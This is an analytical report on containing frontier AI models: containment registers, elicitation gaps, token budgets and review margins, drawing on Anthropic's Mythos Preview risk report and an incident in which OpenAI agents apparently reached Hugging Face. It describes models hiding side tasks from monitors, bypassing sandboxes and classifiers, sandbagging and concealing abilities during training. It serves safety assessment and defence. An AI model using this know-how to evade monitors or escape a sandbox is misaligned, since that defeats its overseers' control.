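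Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, shows how much can change between one model and the next. Although this was the company's best-aligned model so far, its skill in software engineering and hacking also made it better at working around restrictions. Several premises from earlier risk reports had become weaker:

- **Experience with earlier models.** Anthropic had seen no sign that its previous models pursued hidden goals, which was some evidence about a successor trained in a similar way. It gave this evidence less weight because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases.
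- **Inability.** Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every task in its six harm scenarios, given enough computing time, no monitoring and repeated attempts. It generally stopped relying on inability, except for the ability to act covertly and to succeed without practice.
- **Inability to act covertly.** One test asks a model to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models reasoned at length, earlier ones almost never succeeded. Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time.
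- **Blocking controls.** For its most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic relies on either a sandbox or a classifier that blocks risky actions. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these, since the model had already bypassed earlier versions for harmless purposes.

A new control can introduce a new assumption. Anthropic now uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its sandboxes, which should make them stronger. But this works only if the model reports what it finds and does not deliberately underperform (sandbag).

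In places, Anthropic says how it expects a premise to expire. For example, staff check the model's work because they don't fully trust it, and the company expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. It also says its conclusions do not automatically extend to similar later models, and that it is likely to repeat the analysis for any new training run that could change those conclusions.

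Premises also need to be checked after they are written down. Anthropic warned in the same report that its sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured" in ways that a model as able as Mythos Preview could exploit. By then, at least one environment used in its cybersecurity tests had been open to the internet since January, but the company did not find out until July. The warning may have referred to different flaws. Still, the public version of the report gives no deadline for checking every test environment for an open connection.

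### A sample register

A containment register lists the assumptions that could expire, with a check for each. The sample below takes its assumptions and test results from Anthropic's report and is presented as if a developer had written it on the day the report came out, April 7, 2026. The warning signs and review dates are invented.

| Control | Premise | Ability that would break it | Model tested | Warning sign | Review date |
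|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads agents' transcripts | A model can't reliably hide a side task from the monitor | Controlling what its written reasoning reveals | Mythos Preview: about 3.8% success when reasoning at length | Success rate passes 10%, or staff find a hidden action that the monitor missed | July 7, or before staff use the next model |
| Secrecy about the monitor's gaps | The model doesn't know where the monitor is blind | Working out the monitor's design from code or documents | Mythos Preview: did not name the main gaps when asked to guess | A model mentions a gap, or a description of one appears in a shared file | May 7 |
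| Sandbox for training and tests | No machine has a route out that the model can use | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Mythos Preview: "somewhat likely" to fail to escape | A test machine connects to an outside address, or a model keeps trying after a block | April 14, then weekly |
| Human review of code and research | Staff check the work because they expect mistakes | Being right so often that staff stop checking | Mythos Preview: still makes mistakes that staff recognise | Time spent per review falls while the volume of work rises | July 7 |

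The sandbox has the earliest review date because the basic check, trying to reach an outside address from a test machine, takes little effort. If Anthropic had run this check on April 14 and included the environments its contractor had built, it might have found the open connections more than three months sooner.

Secrecy is the weakest control in the table. Anthropic reports that a human tester's best strategy got past the monitor almost every time, so the protection depends on models not learning that strategy. The premise about human review is unusual because an improvement that everyone wants would break it, and no test for dangerous abilities would reveal the failure.

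The third column lists abilities because the security team can learn very little from a new model's name. When the team gets a new model's test results, it can check the column for any abilities that have improved and review those rows early.

### The objection that this is paperwork

Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision that managers have already made. One was complaining about safety-case "shelf-ware" in 2008. Feakins and colleagues report a similar criticism from Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, because a company that writes its own case usually wants to release the product and can always find something reassuring to say.

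Feakins and colleagues reply that the criticism applies to how the AI field has used safety cases, as justifications written after the model is built. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because its makers took care throughout its development, not just because the test flights didn't crash.

DeepMind's external reviewers reach a similar conclusion, arguing that tests of the product can't assure safety alone, however good they are. Results for one version may not apply after an update. The testing software may contain errors, or the model may have tampered with it. A company may also relax its oversight under commercial pressure, or give safety work to people without the right training. If the reviewers are right, a developer that dropped the documents and kept only the tests would lose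 track of several ways the tests could mislead it.

A register is useful only if someone acts differently because of it. OpenAI's on-call staff would have known on June 27 that a containment assumption had failed if they'd had a row stating that agents on separate tasks cannot communicate, with instructions to pause if they do. They might still have let the run continue, but someone would have had to overrule a written instruction.

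### Dynamic safety cases and their cost

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer updates as new data arrive, in some versions automatically. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, demonstrate the idea in a driving simulator, with software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They give each claim a score for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a constant W, usually set at 2, the scores are:

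- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

In design tests the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. Some uncertainty is then added by hand in case the test data were poor. In use, a monitor checks whether the share of missed cones stays below a limit. Confidence rises gradually while it does and drops immediately when it doesn't.

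This method can give badly wrong results for containment if the developer counts the wrong runs. In the hypothetical sandbox with an unnoticed flaw, 40,000 runs passed without an escape. Entering them as favourable observations gives a belief of 0.99995 that the sandbox is secure. But the older models never looked for a way out, so none of those runs tested the sandbox's security. If the developer counts only the runs in which a model looked for a way out, r and s are both zero and the uncertainty is correctly 1.

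Clymer and colleagues outline a dynamic case for misuse safeguards. A hypothetical developer keeps paying people to attack its safeguards after release, and estimates the current risk from how long the attacks take. It also forecasts the risk one month ahead, assuming that it can fix any problem within a month. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in, but the forecast does have to reach at least as far ahead as the time needed to notice a problem and repair it. A month may be too short, since OpenAI took about eight weeks after first seeing the message board to conclude that its models had probably broken into Hugging Face.

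The external review took four person-months to complete one round on one kind of risk from one model. If other reviews took similar effort, a developer that released a model every three months would need about 16 person-months a year for each kind of risk, plus the labour for monitoring and continuous attacks on its safeguards. A frontier company can staff that, but time is a tighter constraint because a three-month review takes about as long as the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It may be more practical to keep the register current and rebuild the full argument only when a trigger reopens it.

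## Measuring what a new model can do at full effort

A containment register is only as reliable as the test results in it. A model that solves a task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with better prompting, tools, time or training. If this gap is large enough, a sandbox that appears from test results to have a comfortable containment margin may have none.

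### How a test runs

In guidelines that METR (2024) published for testing autonomous abilities, evaluators take these steps:

1. Divide the tasks into a practice set and a final set.
2. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and connect it to the best scaffold available. It needs at least a command line, room to reason and a way to keep track of a long task.
3. Run the practice set, read the transcripts and work out why each attempt failed.
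4. Fix what they can and repeat, until they have dealt with every major cause of failure or at least the top five.
5. Run the final set and correct any failure that has nothing to do with ability.
6. Write a report, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

A model's measured ability depends heavily on how evaluators classify its failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a simple fix would work on almost any task, for instance when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators may count such a run as a success. A failure is "real" if there is no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. For example, if a model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of time, a fix would help on that task but might hurt on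 others.

METR described these rules as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR calls this much elicitation labour-intensive but hopes a small, experienced team can do it within a month.

### Prompts, tools and refusals

Testers can often raise a model's score by adding worked examples, telling the model to reason step by step, or connecting it to a browser or to software that divides a job among several copies. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes this work as part science and part craft. AISI's researchers record what helped and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

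*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results for each technique to estimate how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a plain model would need C′ to match it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains of more than 5, and some more than 20. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. It needed no training, but each answer took about ten times as much computation to produce. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator or search engine had a gain of more than 20 on some benchmarks and took about 0.1% of the original training computation.

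Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, mostly helps with arithmetic. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their models, so prompting for it probably adds much less today. The broader finding has held up better because it is about how much a finished model can still improve.

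Refusals can hide an ability completely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). The public version scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy beat the experts' score of roughly 20%.

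Removing the refusals took one extra stage of reinforcement learning and did little harm to the model's general abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends keeping such low-refusal models for testing, since even attackers with few resources can bypass refusals. The larger drawback is that the developer now has to guard a model that will help with almost anything.

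### Attempts and computing budget

If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Testers rarely run that many. If a model fails five times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

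Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They think a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter anyone hoping to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Testers also limit the length of each attempt, usually in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference in hacking tests, because most models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

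Scores in these tests rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 at that rate, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Newer models may cost more to run, and people still have to read the transcripts.

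A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, measures the gap by estimating the longest hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about two hours to 14. AISI says the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation.

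Low token limits reduce a model's performance most on long tasks, because longer tasks take more tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model got through it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same scaffold. Each model got five attempts per task under each of two conditions, with up to 999 submissions per attempt. The models learned whether each submission was correct in only one condition. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the token limit above the one testers normally use.

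| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

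The gains in software are small partly because the starting limits were high. AISI starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks by 10 million. Medicine is a clearer exception, since a budget more than 600 times larger produced almost no gain.

For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues used existing AISI data on ten models, all of which were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found no plateau on two simulated networks, where using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%.

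These scores are generous in one respect, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told which answers were right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. An attacker asking about biology usually has nobody to check the answers, but a model trying to break out of a sandbox finds out immediately whether an attempt worked. High-budget results are therefore more realistic for containment than for many kinds of misuse.

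Defenders may gain less than attackers from larger budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on hacking exercises, though unevenly, but brought no meaningful improvement in investigating security records, a defensive task. This was one comparison on two benchmarks. If the result holds more widely, a developer can't assume that an AI monitor will keep up with an agent when both get ten times the budget.

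### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Even good prompting doesn't reveal some of a model's abilities, so testers also train the model further on the task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

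On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one recognisable subset of problems could also recover the ability on the others. When the examples were often wrong, training recovered only part of the hidden ability, no matter how many examples the researchers added. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of it if the researchers could recognise good answers and the model's initial attempts weren't too poor.

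This was good news for testers in 2024, but the models were small and the researchers knew they had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable when a model is more capable than the people writing the examples, as is increasingly true of frontier models. One reason, according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, is that a model may do best with strategies no human would use, so training it to copy humans could limit its performance. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines another problem, which is that a model could conceal an ability during the training itself.

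OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer fine-tuning its own model to be harmful. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They played that attacker using OpenAI's own training methods.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned a model to test how capable it could become in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained it with a web browser and a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. Its scores rose substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could look things up, but it still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on every internal biology test but one. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 exercises. Its score on the hardest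 set rose by only a few points, within the margin of error, and no version completed any task in simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High", the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the weights.

The biology result is more reassuring than the hacking one. Most of the hacking failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and lack of hacking skill played little part. Developers have since trained other models to persist for hours, so these weaknesses weren't permanent. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons their estimate may be too low, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can try to improve on OpenAI's results, using methods that didn't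 exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

### Why an old gap may not fit a new model

A developer that adds the gap measured on one model to the next model's score could underestimate what the next model can do. In AISI's estimates, one recent model scored about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about four hours at 50 million, a gap of a little over three hours. The gap at the current frontier is 12 hours. The ratio between the two scores changed much less, from about six to seven, so multiplying by the earlier ratio would have worked better than adding the earlier gap. But AISI also finds that progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the ratio should keep growing too.

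A larger token budget doesn't help a model that has lost track of its task, but each generation has removed some of the obstacles that made older models waste large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, though their token savings were less consistent. AISI reports that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so a quick check on a few favourite tasks could easily mislead.

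A small gap is not always reassuring either. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because it had reached its limit, whereas Mythos Preview stopped after completing most of the attack. Even on the longest of AISI's shorter tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget could hardly raise those scores, so the developer would need harder tasks to measure a gap. Mythos Preview is the newest model in McFadyen and colleagues' data, but Anthropic has since released Mythos 5 and 5.1.

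### Ability that arrives after release

After a developer clears a model, other people keep finding better ways to use it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that fails an assessment with current tools may pass it with tools released later. Suppose a model solves 8% of a developer's hacking tasks in January, below an alert threshold of 20%. In May, someone publishes a free scaffold that keeps better notes and divides the work among several copies of the model, which now solves 25%. The weights haven't changed, so no release review is due, and the developer may find out only if somebody reruns the test.

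No developer appears to have published a case like this for a frontier model it had already cleared, but the conditions that could produce one are well documented. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million and found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of training, or under $500,000 for GPT-4. Some techniques cost less than 0.01%, or $5,000. Many more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a frontier model. Falling prices have a similar effect, because an attacker with a fixed budget can buy more tokens each year.

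A developer can retest and restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Before releasing the weights, it therefore has to allow for later improvements in what the model can do.

The Forum suggests leaving some room for better techniques or treating results as valid only for a limited time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, requires an updated report when new tools, elicitation or ways of running a model materially change the risk. It also requires one every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions. The first rule is more useful when a new scaffold spreads in a week, but only if someone at the company is assigned to watch for such scaffolds. An easy way to start would be to rerun a small, fixed set of tasks with each important new scaffold.

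### Full effort puts more weight on the sandbox

Many of the steps that bring out a model's full ability also weaken its containment. To measure full ability in ExploitGym, the test involved in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its models without the misuse classifiers, instructions or automatic review of actions used in the public product. The sandbox therefore had to provide protection that usually comes from several layers.

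The methods of elicitation add risks of their own:

- **Tools.** The package server that OpenAI's agents needed for their work was also their main way out.
- **Time and attempts.** An agent with a larger budget has longer to find a flaw, and parallel runs give agents more chances to find one or to help each other.
- **Removing refusals.** A model trained to comply with everything has lost one reason to stop.
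- **Training.** OpenAI had trained the agents that built the second message board during the weeks when the first one existed and the server gave access to the internet. They may have learned that such routes were worth looking for.

A low-effort test is cheaper and easier to contain. It also produces a lower score, which is convenient for a company that wants to release the model. All of these pressures favor underestimating what the model can do.

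Developers can ease the conflict without giving up full-effort tests. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. A developer can run that kind of monitor during a test with its blocking switched off, and have it pause the run only when an agent goes outside the exercise. This should have little effect on the score, because the test isn't meant to measure attacks on other people's systems.

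Testers can also check whether a risky permission is worth granting. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser for hacking exercises, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Testers could have left out internet access for that model with very little loss. A newer model might make better use of internet access, so testers would need to repeat the check.

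A more drastic option is to skip the most dangerous tests and assume that the model has the abilities they measure. This makes sense once a model scores near the top on every available test, because another high score would change nothing. It works less well for designing a sandbox, since the security team still needs to know how strong an attacker the sandbox must withstand.

### When the effort is enough and what to report

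One sign that a test used enough effort is that a larger budget no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2, where y is the score in percentage points and cap is the largest budget tested. g is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold larger budget if it kept improving at the same rate. A model that scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million has a g of about 10, so the test hasn't found the model's limit.

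In this analysis, a curve counts as levelling off when g is below 1, meaning that the last doubling raised the score by less than 0.3 points. With 71 tasks and five attempts each, 0.3 points is about one successful attempt, so luck could easily determine whether a curve meets this threshold. Any plateau also applies only to the scaffold and tools used in the test.

Economic limits on test budgets make sense for assessing criminal misuse but not containment. METR's example framework lets testers stop when scores level off or when a run costs as much as paying a skilled human for the same task. Irregular proposes looking for the budget that gives the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Criminals could hire a person instead, but an agent inside the developer's own systems isn't paying for its tokens. The budget for containment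 tests should therefore be at least as large as the longest run the developer allows its own staff to start.

The Forum's standard is to match what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources, which is useful only if the developer says what those resources are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 75% for promising to match realistic adversaries, but noted that it didn't specify the attackers' resources or how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. OpenAI's description of a gpt-oss attacker with a budget in the millions is much easier to check.

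METR also recommends having another team try to beat the score afterwards, and testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model. These may be the best checks available because they can prove the testers wrong. For example, if a second team does much better in a week, the first result was too low.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities, without the elicitation behind it, is really a claim about a test configuration. At a minimum, a report should include:

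- the exact model version, and whether it still refused requests
- the tools, scaffold and feedback it had
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost
- the number of tasks and attempts, and how the testers scored them
- any fine-tuning, with the data and computing used
- whether the score was still rising at the largest budget
- the reasons for the remaining failures
- the changes that would make the result out of date

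METR's example framework would add at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. It would also have developers tell evaluators whether anyone had spent at least a week on elicitation for complex agent tasks, and whether any training might have reduced the tested abilities without anyone noticing.

A register entry is much more useful to a security team if it includes the test conditions and whether the score was still rising. For example, "34% on hacking tasks" could be expanded to "at least 34% of 71 hacking tasks, five attempts each, 50 million tokens, refusals removed, no fine-tuning, still rising by 10 points per tenfold increase".

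## Setting a margin and the date of the next review

The review dates in the sample register were invented. A real security team would need a reason to choose July 7 over October 7, and a test result alone isn't enough, because it only describes the model on the day of the test. The team also has to estimate how much more capable a model can be before the control fails, and how soon a model will reach that point.

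### Counting the margin in doublings

METR expresses a model's ability as a task length, which it calls a time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a task length of eight hours completes about half of the jobs that would take a person eight hours. The figure for the best models has grown by repeated doubling, so it makes sense to count a containment margin in doublings as well:

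M = log₂(H / (k × T))

Here H is the longest task length at which testers have shown that the control holds, T is the model's measured task length, and k is an allowance for the elicitation gap. M is the number of doublings left, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the time to expiry.

Suppose a developer pays skilled attackers to spend 32 hours trying to escape a sandbox, and they fail, so H is 32. The newest model has a task length of 8 hours, and testers think better tools and more tokens could double it, so k is 2. (All these numbers are invented.) Then H / (k × T) is 32 / 16, or 2, and M is 1. If ability doubles every four months, the evidence for the sandbox expires in four months.

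With k = 4, no margin is left, and the sandbox needs a new test before the model runs in it. Underestimating k by a factor of two takes as much time off the margin as a real doubling of ability, which is worrying because k is usually the number the team knows least about. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks rose about sevenfold with a larger token budget, and a k of 7 would put M at −0.8. But if the team measured T with the large budget, T already includes most of that gap and k should be smaller.

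A negative M means that nobody has tested the control against an attacker as capable as this model may be, not that the model will escape.

The formula can also make a control look safer than it is, because a model can succeed at tasks much longer than T. METR fits a curve on which success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose the eight-hour model reaches 80% success on tasks one-fifth as long. On that curve, it would complete about 23% of 32-hour tasks and have about a 93% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. With k = 1, the formula gives this model two doublings of margin. Its success rate drops to 5% only on tasks about 30 times as long as T, which is nearly five doublings. A team that plans thousands of runs in a sandbox should therefore require a minimum margin well above zero.

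The review also has to start before the expiry date. If retesting the sandbox takes three weeks and repairing it takes another five, a four-month margin leaves about two months before work must begin. A review as slow as the external review of DeepMind's safety case would leave about one month.

### How fast ability doubles

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 130.8 days on data from 2023 onwards and 196.5 days on data since 2019. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 was about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). The four-month doubling time in the example is therefore close to the real figure.

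Across that interval, one doubling of margin lasts between 3.4 and 5.2 months. Planning with the shorter figure makes sense, since an early review wastes some staff time but a late one may come after an escape.

Even the short figure assumes that the trend will continue, and the trend has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's general capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's measure sped up by 40% that October. A developer that had fitted a doubling time at the start of 2024 would have scheduled its next reviews too late. Informed forecasters have also underestimated progress more recently. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a forecast that the best task length would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. Claude Opus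 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours early that year.

The doubling time describes the industry's best models, while a sandbox contains whichever model the developer is running. The ability of the model in the sandbox changes mostly in steps, when a successor replaces it. The calculated date is therefore the latest date for a review, and a new model is a reason to review the sandbox earlier.

### A jump of seven months

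Claude Mythos Preview was the largest recent step in hacking ability. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

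At a four-month doubling time, a model seven months ahead of trend reduces the margin by 1.75 doublings, which in the example takes it from 1 to −0.75. The developer would then have a model that might manage tasks of about 54 hours in a sandbox tested for 32. To absorb that jump and still leave room for three months of ordinary progress, the developer would have needed a margin of 2.5 doublings, or about 90 hours of failed attacks. This conversion assumes that hacking ability doubles as fast as METR's mostly software-based measure, which Epoch AI's index doesn't establish. The interval of three to 13 months is also wide, corresponding to between 0.75 and 3.25 doublings.

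Some of the scepticism came from testing the wrong version. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to outside partners in April. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't separate the two models. A developer could make either mistake in its own register by entering a checkpoint's score under the finished model's name or by using a test that no longer separates strong models.

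The jump was in exploiting known flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding new ones. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but they had also received a lot of free computing to search with, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

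An agent needs both skills to break out of a properly sealed sandbox, so a large improvement in one still matters. Two of the companies that tested Mythos Preview noted that it could combine minor flaws into a serious one. Security teams routinely leave minor flaws unrepaired because each is harmless by itself. The containment assumption that this is safe may no longer hold with this model.

### Where task length is the wrong measure

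The formula works best when breaking a control resembles long, skilled technical work, such as getting through the software that isolates a test machine. Even then, T is uncertain. METR concedes that the newest models fail relatively few of its current tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* adds that the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. In March METR corrected a statistical error, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. That correction alone changes the margin by about a month. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

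The newest models may have no time-horizon figure. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some releases late or skip them. As of October, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without a figure. A developer therefore has to measure its own models, as it already must for those it hasn't released.

*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* (2025) argues that the number also mixes stamina, coding skill and expertise, because METR's short tasks tend to be easy while its long ones need specialist knowledge. A model could gain mostly in stamina without changing the number much, which would matter a great deal for a sandbox that depends on models giving up.

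Some controls in the sample register depend little on task length. Hiding a side task from a monitor may take minutes, and human review weakens as the model makes fewer mistakes. A sandbox with an open internet connection has an H close to zero, regardless of what the attackers reported about the rest of it. OpenAI's agents together passed limits that none could have passed alone, so using the task length of a single agent would have given the wrong answer.

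For these controls, the team needs a measure that tracks the failure more directly. The monitor's row already has one, the share of secret side tasks that go unnoticed. That share was 3.8% and would have to double about 1.4 times to reach the 10% limit. Nobody has published a doubling time for it, so the team can't turn this margin into a date. It has to let events trigger its reviews instead, and repeat the test with every new model.

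### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is a level of ability set below a capability threshold to give the developer time to prepare. Google DeepMind's framework describes early-warning tests with such a threshold, which signals when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

The gap between the two levels must be at least as large as the progress expected between tests. Suppose a developer needs stronger containment at a task length of 32 hours and tests every six months. If task length doubles every four months, models gain 1.5 doublings between tests, so the alert must be set at about 11 hours or lower. Allowing for a sudden jump equal to another seven months of progress lowers it to about 3.4 hours, a level that Opus 4.6 had passed by early 2026. An alert set that low would give no warning if every current model already triggered it.

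Even with monthly tests, the gap has to be two doublings and the alert has to be at 8 hours, because the jump accounts for most of the gap. Testing checkpoints during training would probably help more than testing more often, since it could reveal part of a jump before the model is finished.

In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, DeepMind assumes that a result below the alert threshold also covers models built before the next tests. This is a prediction about the speed of progress, which a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro can't confirm. DeepMind partly allows for this, since its framework says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The alert worked as intended for hacking, where the card reports that the model had already reached the alert threshold and that DeepMind thought later revisions might reach the critical level within months.

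Anthropic tried something similar but couldn't measure the gap. An early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between what its tests covered and the danger level. In a 2024 compliance review, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

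### Earlier rules based on compute and the calendar

The first frameworks used numbers to avoid relying on judgement. They measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in the algorithms' efficiency. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

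GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. But Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, explained that the delay had allowed better elicitation, and extended the interval to six months. The longer interval is reasonable if the extra time goes into better tests, because a rushed test with a low score would be worse than a late one. However, the length of tasks that models can complete has roughly doubled every four months since then, so it now nearly triples between reviews six months apart.

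By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced tests at fixed steps with periodic reports on all its models.

### What triggers a new assessment now

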